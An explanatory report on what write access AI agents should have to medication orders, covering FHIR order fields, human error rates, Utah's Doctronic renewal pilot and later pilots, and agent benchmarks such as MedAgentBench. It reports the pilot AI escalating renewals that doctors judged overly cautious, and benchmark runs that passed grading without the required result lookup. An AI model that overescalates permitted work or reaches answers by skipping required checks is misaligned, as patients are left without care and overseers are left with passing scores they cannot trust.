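# What write access should AI agents have to clinical medication orders?

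## What would it mean for an AI agent to write a medication order?

A medication order is an instruction to supply or give a medicine to a patient, usually called a prescription outside hospital. Clinicians place most orders through an electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, test results and current medicines. AI agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text, and they can now work inside EHRs. Some agents draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. Utah has approved one agent to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor reviewing them first, once the agent has passed the early review phases.

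Write access is permission to create, change, renew or stop an order, as opposed to reading it. Software clearly distinguishes the two. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied agents on a test EHR that could use GET requests to fetch data, such as a blood result, and POST requests to submit something new, such as an order. The clinical distinction is much less clear, because one POST request might leave a suggestion for a doctor to read in the morning, while another might lead to a patient receiving a drug within the hour.

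### One order, from decision to patient

Suppose a hospital patient's blood test shows a low magnesium level. A doctor prescribes by deciding to replace the magnesium, choosing a product, dose, route and timing, and signing the order. During this process, the EHR may display an alert about a problem such as an interaction or an unusually large dose. Doctors can dismiss most alerts and continue, which is called an alert override. A hard stop is stricter because it blocks the order, and the person or agent placing the order cannot dismiss it.

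A pharmacist then reviews the order (pharmacist verification) before the pharmacy releases the medicine. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports that pharmacists at a Saudi primary care centre caught errors in children's prescriptions by looking up references, recalculating doses and using clinical judgement, and then contacted the prescriber. After verification, the pharmacy supplies the medicine (dispensing).

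The next step is administration. In hospital a nurse gives the dose, often after scanning barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. A chain of scans that confirms both match the order is called a barcode closed loop. Some hospitals want a second person involved for high-alert medicines, such as insulin and anticoagulants, which are likely to cause serious harm if used in error. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hong Kong emergency department where a second, senior nurse verifies these medicines separately from the first. This is an independent double check, in which the second person works out the answer without seeing the first person's. In a primed check, the second person sees the answer and confirms it. A doctor who signs an agent's draft is doing a primed check, unless they work out the dose before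 looking. This leaves the doctor open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion, or the absence of a warning, in place of one's own judgement.

The last step is monitoring. Someone repeats the blood test, checks whether the magnesium has risen, and decides whether to order more. In automated dosing, a program sets or changes the dose by itself, based on measurements. A familiar example is an insulin pump that adjusts its dose using readings from a glucose sensor.

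Most of these steps leave a record of their own. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard for storing and exchanging health data, and the standards body HL7 publishes it. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* lists four related records:

- MedicationRequest, the order itself, with the medicine, dose instructions, requester and number of repeats;
- MedicationDispense, the supply of the product;
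- MedicationAdministration, the dose that the patient actually received;
- MedicationStatement, a report, from the patient or a clinician, that the patient is taking something.

None of the four resources is dedicated to the pharmacist's review, although an order can link to a record of an issue such as a duplicate therapy or a drug interaction. Monitoring results are recorded separately, as observations. MedicationRequest is the important one for write access because, as HL7 explains, it authorises both dispensing and administration. Pharmacists and nurses can question an active order, but they mostly work from it rather than deciding the treatment again.

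### The acts inside "write access"

Every MedicationRequest has two required fields, intent and status. HL7's *Medication request intent* defines a proposal as a suggestion that gives nobody authority to act, a plan as an intention that gives others no authority to act, and an order as a request with the authority to carry it out. Status records the request's current stage. HL7's *Medicationrequest status* defines a draft as a request that is not yet actionable, for example because it needs sign-off. An active request is actionable, and a stopped one was permanently halted before the patient received every dose.

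With these labels it is possible to pull apart seven acts that people tend to lump together.

| Act | Effect on the patient | Typical FHIR encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | None, until a clinician writes an order | Intent "proposal" |
| Drafting | None, until an authorised person signs | Intent "order", status "draft" |
| Signing | The order takes effect | Status moves from "draft" to "active" |
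| Renewing | The same medicine continues at the same dose | New order, linked to the one it replaces |
| Changing a dose | More or less of the same medicine | Updated order, or a new one replacing the old |
| Stopping | The medicine ends | Status moves from "active" to "stopped" |
| Starting a new medicine | The patient meets a drug for the first time | New order with nothing to replace |

Proposing and drafting an order look nearly identical on a screen and differ mostly in how they are recorded. A draft becomes active when someone updates the same record. Under HL7's *Order Initiation*, part of a draft guide to ordering workflows, a proposal can never become an order, so the clinician's system must create a new record that points back to the proposal. If an agent proposes 2 grams and the doctor orders 1 gram, both figures stay on record, but if the agent drafts 2 grams and the doctor edits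 the draft before signing, the first figure is kept only if the system stores earlier versions. This affects the audit trail, which is the record of who or what did each thing to an order, when, and on what information.

An HL7 working group accepted, with modifications, a change request that treats a recommendation from decision-support software as a proposal, a clinician's recommendation as a plan, and only the clinician's order as an order. Similarly, in the ballot text for the next FHIR release, HL7's *MedicationRequest* (2026), devices, the category that covers software, may create proposals and plans, but "Original orders can be created by a Practitioner only". That restriction is an explanatory comment, which the data format does not enforce. The requester field still accepts a device, and HL7 defines the requester as whoever started the request and "has responsibility for its activation".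 A hospital that wants to bar an agent from live orders has to build that restriction into its own permissions.

Another intent value, reflex order, comes closer to autonomy. It describes a supplementary authorisation generated automatically, based on a parent order and the first results of acting on it. For example, a doctor could sign a magnesium-replacement protocol, and an agent could issue the follow-up doses as reflex orders when new blood results arrive. The agent would then be acting within a decision that a person had already made.

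A renewal is different from a refill. In HL7's example, an order for 30 tablets plus three repeats lets a pharmacy dispense four times, for 120 tablets in all, without a new decision. Once the repeats run out or the prescription expires, a renewal requires a new authorisation. At that point, somebody is supposed to ask whether the patient still needs the medicine and can still take it safely.

Stopping an order is also more complicated than the table suggests. FHIR uses "cancelled" for an order withdrawn before any dose, "stopped" for one halted partway, and "entered-in-error" for one that was a mistake from the start, though the patient may already have taken some of the drug. HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows*, another page of the draft guide, lets only the party that created a request modify it directly. Anyone else sends a proposal to change or cancel it. Under that rule, an agent could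 withdraw its own draft but would have to ask before changing or cancelling a doctor's order.

A hospital can permit an agent to perform some of these acts and not others. A permission tier is a defined level of write access with its own limits and review requirements. A tier might let an agent renew medicines but not start them, restrict it to a formulary (a list of medicines it may order), and require escalation (handing the case to a clinician) whenever a patient falls outside the rules.

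### Errors, harm and severity

A medication error is a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or to patient harm while the medicine is in the control of a health professional, patient or consumer. An adverse drug event is harm that a medicine causes, whether or not anybody made an error. The two only partly overlap. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose before the patient receives it, there has been an error but no adverse drug event. A first allergic reaction to a correctly chosen antibiotic is an adverse drug event, even though nobody made a mistake.

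The common scale for the severity of medication errors is a nine-category index from a US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022). Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error. Categories B to D are errors without harm, ranging from one that never reached the patient (B) to one that reached the patient and required monitoring (D). Categories E to H are errors with harm, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment (E) to harm that required an intervention to sustain life (H). Category I is an error that may have contributed to a death.

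The index grades errors by outcome, so the same wrong dose of insulin is category B if a pharmacist catches it and category I if the patient dies. The severity of a hospital's errors therefore depends on its checks and on luck as well as on its prescribers. Tests without real patients have no outcomes to grade, so researchers have to assign potential severity instead. Ghafouri, for instance, grouped the nine categories into four tiers and put a dose ten times too high in the top tier and a dose ten times too low in the one below. No clinician had reviewed those assignments.

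### How often human prescribers err

The most useful national estimates of medication error come from England. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden* (Elliott, Camacho, Faria and colleagues, 2020) pooled UK studies of error at each stage. It gives error rates per item for prescribing, dispensing and monitoring, per dose for administration, and per discharge prescription, however many items it lists, for the move out of hospital.

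| Stage | Primary care | Care homes | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 4.2% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Discharge prescription | No UK data | No UK data | 20.8% |
| Dispensing | 3.1% | 9.8% | No UK data |
| Administration | Not counted | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Monitoring | Under 2% | Under 2% | No UK data |

Scaled up, these rates give 237 million errors a year. Hospital Pharmacy Europe attributes 54.4% of them to administration and 21.3% to prescribing. Administration accounts for more errors partly because each dose counts as a separate opportunity for error, and most of its errors are minor. Severe harm was possible in 7.3% of hospital prescribing errors and 0.3% of administration errors. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives roughly one potentially severe prescribing error per 150 hospital items and roughly one potentially severe administration error per 1,800 doses. The second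 figure is less certain because it draws on studies of particular patient groups. In primary care, where only 0.81% of prescribing errors were potentially severe, the same calculation gives about one per 2,900 items. An agent that renews tablets for outpatients is therefore compared with a much lower human rate of potentially severe errors than an agent that drafts orders on a ward.

The team's original report, *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018), says that staff probably intercept many of these errors before they reach patients, but that nobody knows how many. Elliott and colleagues also could not trace errors through to harm, so they started from adverse drug events that reviewers had judged definitely avoidable. They estimated that these events cause or contribute to 1,708 deaths a year. The hospital part of that estimate is based on one study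 of 3,695 patient episodes, in which adverse drug events contributed to 14 deaths.

*Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 error reports that Korean pharmacists filed between 2013 and mid-2021. Prescribing accounted for 89.5% of the errors, and pharmacists or patients caught 88.3% of all errors before the patient took the medicine. Among the errors that did harm, however, 73.3% arose in dispensing and only 10.0% in prescribing. Pharmacists chose what to report, so the proportions are not true rates, but the pattern makes sense because pharmacists can catch a prescriber's mistake, while often nobody checks for theirs. Interception is much rarer where later checks are weak. *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward* counted 491 errors in an Ethiopian emergency ward, of which staff had intercepted about 2%.

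Other published rates vary so widely that a single "human error rate" is close to meaningless. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* cites earlier reviews of paper prescribing with median error rates from 7% to 32% of orders. The outpatient studies in *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* report rates from 0% to 91% of medicines. Much of this variation comes from how studies define and measure errors. One pharmacy system, in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, recorded dispensing errors in 0.0063% of orders before it brought in new technology, about one five-hundredth of the English primary care rate. That gap is too large to be explained by more careful staff alone.

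Prescribing errors also depend on the ordering software. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised user test in which 28.3% of 120 orders contained an error when participants used current practice, compared with 6.6% of 120 when they used a tool built around the reason for treatment. Bad interface design causes some apparently human errors, so an agent that outperforms clinicians using a poor ordering screen may not outperform the same clinicians using a good one.

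A fair comparison has to use the same unit (item, dose or prescription), definition of error, severity and setting. It also has to count errors at the same stage of the medication process. The English prescribing rates include errors that somebody later caught, so they are a reasonable comparison for an agent whose orders still go to a pharmacist. If the agent's orders skip verification, the right comparison is the error rate of the prescriber and pharmacist together, which nobody has measured nationally.

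### Harm from leaving an order alone

An agent that writes no order when in doubt can still do harm. The patient with low magnesium is in danger while no order exists. Ghafouri's scheme puts a skipped replacement in the top severity tier when the level is below 1.0 mg/dL, alongside the tenfold overdose. Human staff often omit doses too, and omitted doses were the most common type of error in the Ethiopian ward, at 26% of the total.

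Renewals carry the same risk, but it is harder to notice. An agent that renews a medicine at an unchanged dose alters nothing in the record, but the renewal is an error if the patient is overdue a blood test or should have stopped the drug months ago. Elliott and colleagues assumed that monitoring errors arise only in repeat items, which make up 77% of items dispensed in English primary care. These errors are rare per item, but 16.4% of them had the potential for severe harm, a larger share than at any other stage.

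FHIR lets a prescriber mark a request as routine, urgent, "asap" or "stat" (immediate), but an urgent order doesn't help the patient while it sits in draft awaiting a signature. Every review step that protects against wrong orders also delays correct ones, and an agent that escalates too readily adds to the review queue.

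## What are AI systems already allowed to do with prescriptions?

Drafting orders is the least contested permission. In February 2026 Oracle Health, a large EHR vendor, introduced an agent that turns a consultation into draft orders for a doctor to approve. Because the doctor still signs, a hospital can use such a tool without a change to the rules on who may prescribe. The safeguard is the doctor's review, which the draft itself influences. A doctor who has just finished the consultation should be well placed to notice a wrong drug, but an order the agent left out is harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to it.

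Utah has gone further. In 2024 its legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax particular state rules for one company's product, under supervision (a "regulatory sandbox"). According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, which for prescribing is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

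On 6 January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

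### From request to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* permits the AI only to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties had signed the agreement by 24 October 2025.

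A patient first creates an account and proves their identity through an outside company such as CLEAR or ID.me, which is meant to stop one person from using multiple accounts to collect extra supplies. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches the verified identity. If the software can't make the match, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than access to a doctor.

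Next, Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing records from across the United States. If the doctor has changed the dose or schedule since the patient's bottle was filled, the newer prescription should show up, and the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The chatbot then interviews the patient. Someone renewing a blood pressure tablet, for instance, has to confirm the drug, dose and route, say what it is for and whether it is working, and report any side effects, allergies and symptoms. The chatbot also asks about other medicines and supplements, to check for interactions, and about recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the blood tests needed for that drug. Much of this information depends on what patients know and choose to disclose.

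If the answers satisfy the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes directly to the patient's pharmacy. The AI must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. The company promises to log every decision point and to have a second language model review every conversation. The agreement also limits how many renewals patients can get before they must see a clinician, but it doesn't specify the number.

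The prescription still carries a doctor's name, but the licensing division agrees not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. After the early phases, a renewal can therefore name a doctor who made no decision about it.

At least one detail has changed since the signing. The agreement says patients will pay nothing for identity verification, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal for verifying identity and retrieving medical records.

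### The drugs on the list

The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries, mostly long-term tablets, inhalers, creams and eye drops. Some, such as vitamin D, acetaminophen and fluoride, are among the safest medicines. The company left out everything that patients inject, including insulin. The formulary also omits warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, whose safe use depends on regular blood tests.

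More surprisingly, the list includes two anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban, which belong to a group that hospitals treat as high-alert. It also includes clopidogrel and ticagrelor, which stop platelets from clumping and can cause bleeding, and glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can lower blood sugar to dangerous levels. Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, was also listed. The state later removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

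### When does a doctor look?

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, licensed doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures to track, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before moving to the next phase.

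Published accounts of these phases conflict. Medical Economics described a review of the first 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the AI could work alone in that class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, also describes a review of 250 per class, but followed directly by random checks on about 10% of prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a review of 250 requests per group of medicines, and then 1,000 reviewed afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in phase two and random sampling in phase three.

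If "class" means one of the formulary's nine drug classes, 250 per class comes to 2,250 decisions before the AI could handle the whole list alone, while the agreement requires 250 patients in total. But a 10% sample in phase two would leave nine in ten renewals unreviewed at a stage where the agreement requires a doctor to review all of them.

The signed agreement is the best guide to what applies. It lets the AI office's director amend Doctronic's protocol in writing, so a change is possible, but a press description is not an amendment. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also described the phases in the agreement's order: every renewal is reviewed before it is sent, then renewals are reviewed soon after issue, then they are randomly sampled. The letter gives no case numbers,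 so the per-class question remains open.

The pilot has moved more slowly than much of the coverage implies. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed it in phase one, with a licensed practitioner authorising every prescription. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop". So seven months after launch, the AI was preparing orders for a doctor to approve, roughly as Oracle's agent does. It had permission on paper to act alone, but the evidence so far comes from supervised use.

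The agreement was also due to expire after 12 months, on 24 October 2026, unless the state granted the single permitted extension of up to another 12 months. The state presumably granted it, because Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running on 19 November.

### How often did doctors agree with it?

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. Doctors then reviewed both groups. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%.

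A higher figure, 97%, counts every renewal that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare. Cases went to the second doctor when the first asked for more information.

Out of 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first doctor approved 91. The second doctor looked at the other 9 and approved about 6, bringing the total approved to about 97 and leaving about 3 that neither doctor approved.

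This procedure can raise the score but can't lower it, because no second doctor reviewed the 91 approved cases. If the two doctors were equally strict, cases approved only by the first should be about as common as cases approved only by the second, which made up 6 in 100. Both doctors would then have approved about 85. The AI's score on the same cases would therefore be about 85% if both doctors must approve, 91% if only one doctor reviews them, and 97% if either doctor's approval is enough. Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors, which looks like the most generous of the three figures.

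Doctors rated the AI's escalations lower, judging 69% appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Across both groups, the AI would have renewed six or seven of every 100 requests that the first doctor would not yet have renewed, and it escalated about nine unnecessarily. The AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could well help patients, but the doctors scored the system before any such tuning, and a looser threshold will probably allow some bad renewals along with the good ones.

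The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. If the interview missed a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI would recommend renewal, the doctor might well approve it, and the case would count as agreement. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors.

Even so, the live results are more informative than what the state had before launch. A state spokesperson told Axios (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026) that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Doctronic's data. This figure probably comes from a study cited in the company's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote that study. Treating a new sore throat differs from deciding whether someone should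 stay on a heart drug, and the rate at which the first doctor agreed with the AI on real renewals was eight percentage points lower.

### January to September

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published a larger set of data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. It also reports that in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there was a safety concern and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

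Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% approval rate. The two percentages most likely count different things. Many requests may end before the AI reaches a decision, for example because the patient wants a drug that isn't on the list or gives up at the identity check. Either way, about three in four requests did not end in a renewal completed by the AI, which matters because the programme's main selling point is access.

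If the 13 cases came from those 600 or so renewals, they make up just over 2%, close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the first five months. They were probably not all dangerous. Doctronic has graded its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale. About three months after launch, the AI office said none of the reported cases had exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, and the company has since said there have been no adverse events.

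A sample this small provides little evidence about rare harm. Even if none of 600 renewals led to a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about one in 200 (the usual 95% upper confidence limit).

 In phase one, doctors also had to approve each renewal before it went out, so the clean record is partly theirs.

*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello complained early on that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, using 10 volunteer clinicians. A third party also tried to trick the system and reported possible weaknesses to the state. The state's AI office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and hard stops block controlled substances.

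### The medical board objects

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the programme only after it went live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill involves a new clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients who come back after six months often have changes in their medical history or situation.

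The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This is a good answer for phase one, but the board objected to renewals without a doctor's assessment, and phase one is meant to lead to those. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also objects that human review becomes occasional after the first batch of cases. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

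### What the AI can't see

Jaiswal and colleagues made a more specific criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, in an article summarised by Nonalgorithmic. They pointed out that nothing in the public materials shows that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", which undermines the escalation rules that are supposed to catch difficult cases.

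An AI system could renew metformin for a diabetes patient whose kidneys have been getting worse. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so a doctor would want to check a recent creatinine result, a blood measure of kidney function. The label photo shows the right drug and name, and Surescripts shows regular refills. The patient feels fine and tells the chatbot that they had their blood test. The renewal passes every check because the AI never opened the record showing the decline in kidney function, which should have stopped it.

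The state had already conceded much of this. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing any prescription. The memorandum lists information that a full record may contain but Surescripts may lack: laboratory trends, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital note that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active.

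The office's main defence is that ordinary renewals are not very well informed either. Clinicians in busy practices often work through refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several existing routes don't meet.

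I find this comparison fair as far as it goes,

 but the office itself sets out its limits. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Long-term treatment is also where past results matter most, and that is exactly what Doctronic renews. The office acknowledges, too, that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review each refill, so nobody knows how high the ordinary standard is.

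### The case for access

The strongest reason to accept some of this risk is that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites estimates that link poor adherence to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It adds that a new-patient appointment in Utah can take weeks or months, and that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. A rule that required an existing health record would exclude many of the people who could benefit most.

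The figure of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for not taking medicines, including forgetting and side effects. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, which he said includes being unable to afford the drug. If both numbers are right, easier renewals could prevent only some fraction of 37,500 deaths. Utah's emergency refill rule shows that the state already tolerates renewals on limited information, but it also gives some patients who run out a stopgap.

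Three months into the pilot, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough history-taking. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that customers like the service but doesn't show whether they would otherwise have gone without their tablets.

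### A compromise on records, and tighter rules for some drugs

The office considered three options: require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free video visit before renewing a prescription, require it to recommend one of those and note the reason if the patient declined, or change nothing. It chose the second, so patients can still get a renewal after refusing both the record request and the video visit.

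Two of the memorandum's reasons look weak. One is that doctors review every renewal, which is true only in phase one. The other is that the formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It leaves out some, but it includes metformin, which the memorandum's first section gives as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter. It also includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and both need blood tests for safe use.

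The memorandum then proposes much stricter conditions for particular drugs:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; 30-day first supply; doctor's visit at about day 90, then review twice a year; current laboratory values on file |
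| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | No AI renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then quarterly |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic) | Blood chemistry on file within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at day 90 |

For the anticoagulants and clopidogrel, this amounts to the hard record requirement that the office had just declined to impose in general. Applying it only to certain drugs seems sensible, since a missing kidney result matters a great deal for apixaban and hardly at all for an antihistamine. But the coverage is inconsistent. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, which is on the formulary and carries a bleeding risk like clopidogrel's. It also doesn't name furosemide, torsemide or hydrochlorothiazide, which are diuretics like chlorthalidone.

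### The pilots that followed

Utah has since approved other companies, including Legion, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits it to renewals, excludes certain drugs and requires hard stops. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's has pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and that the threshold rises to 99% for the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's rates, 91% and 97%, would pass the first test, assuming that Legion counts agreement in a similar way.

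Legion's escalation terms are less reassuring. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 "business hours". Read literally, that is three eight-hour working days, a long time for someone about to run out of an antidepressant.

August AI, a health companion app, also has approval to authorise routine refills. It had not started doing so by 8 October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

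Nolla Health's pilot, which launched in September 2026, goes beyond renewals because the AI can start a treatment. Adults with acne submit photographs of their face and answer questions, and the system picks from a set of treatment pathways that the company has approved in advance. The state has paired this greater authority with much safer drugs than those the AI can renew. The system can prescribe only medicines that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't take severe cases.

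| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before sending | Review after sending | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (signed agreement) | Renew drugs on a list of about 190 | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 cases | Ongoing sampling, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla | Start and renew acne treatments for the skin | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

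Nolla also worked with the state's medical board before launch, which Doctronic had not done. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. That rate would fall short of Legion's threshold, but a poor choice of acne cream is easier to correct than a wrongly renewed psychiatric drug.

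## How often do AI agents get orders wrong?

Doctors in Utah's pilots graded an AI on a narrow question, whether a patient should stay on a medicine. But an agent that writes hospital orders has to find the relevant results in a long record, choose a drug, dose and route, and submit the order in a form that the software accepts. A model can give the correct dose in an exam and still enter it in the wrong patient's chart, so exam scores are a poor guide to whether it should have write access. Tests that have an agent work on a record are more useful, but so far nearly all of them use copies of records, where a wrong order harms nobody.

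### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a test that several later studies have reused. Two doctors wrote its 300 tasks in ten categories, such as looking up a result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. The agent works on a test EHR with the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, about 785,000 entries in all. It has at most eight rounds per task, and in each round it can send a GET request, send a POST request or finish.

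In one type of task, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level. If the level is below a threshold, the agent must order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 below it. With a threshold of 3.5, a patient at 3.2 needs 30 mEq. The task supplies the dosing rule and the product code, so it tests whether an agent can follow a protocol, which is easier than choosing a treatment.

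The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70% of the tasks, including 85% of those that only needed an answer and 54% of those that could need an action. These scores are now out of date. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a second version of the benchmark in which GPT-4.1, also an old model now, reached 91% with better tools and a memory. That version also adds 300 multi-step tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026).

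Even a score of 91% would be very weak evidence of how well an agent prescribes. Ghafouri found that only three of the original 300 tasks require a medication order, so an agent could get all three wrong and still score 99%. In most of the potassium and magnesium tasks, the patient's level is high enough that the right response is to order nothing.

Ghafouri wrote 15 more replacement tasks and ran two open-weight models on the enlarged set. Only 2 of the study's 34 examples of fully correct medication orders came from the agents. Ghafouri scripted the other 32, mostly because no suitable agent run was available, which suggests that these two models rarely completed a medication order properly.

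MedAgentBench also never carries out an order. When an agent posts one, the software checks that the request is readable as data, returns a success message, and discards the request. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because restarting the test EHR would add about 90 seconds to every task. The benchmark later grades the request's content against a set of rules, but the agent is never told whether a real system would have refused it.

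The grading also misses unsafe routes to a correct answer. Ghafouri deleted the required blood test lookup from 38 otherwise correct runs, and the benchmark's grader passed all 38. In 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked at the result that justified that decision. It was right by luck, and might also order nothing for a patient who needs potassium.

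### Running the same case five times

Jiang and colleagues scored only one attempt per task because a single wrong action can have serious consequences in medicine. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that this risk is a reason to score repeated attempts, since one attempt can't show whether a wrong action will recur.

The researchers took 50 MedAgentBench tasks in which an agent may need to write to the record. They tested two small open-weight models, each at two "temperatures", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Each model ran every task five times at each temperature with identical inputs, for 1,000 runs in total. The researchers then compared the orders themselves as well as the pass or fail marks.

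| Number of tasks, out of 50 | Qwen3-4B, low temperature | Qwen3-4B, higher | Llama-3.1-8B, low temperature | Llama-3.1-8B, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ordered something in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs, missing in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
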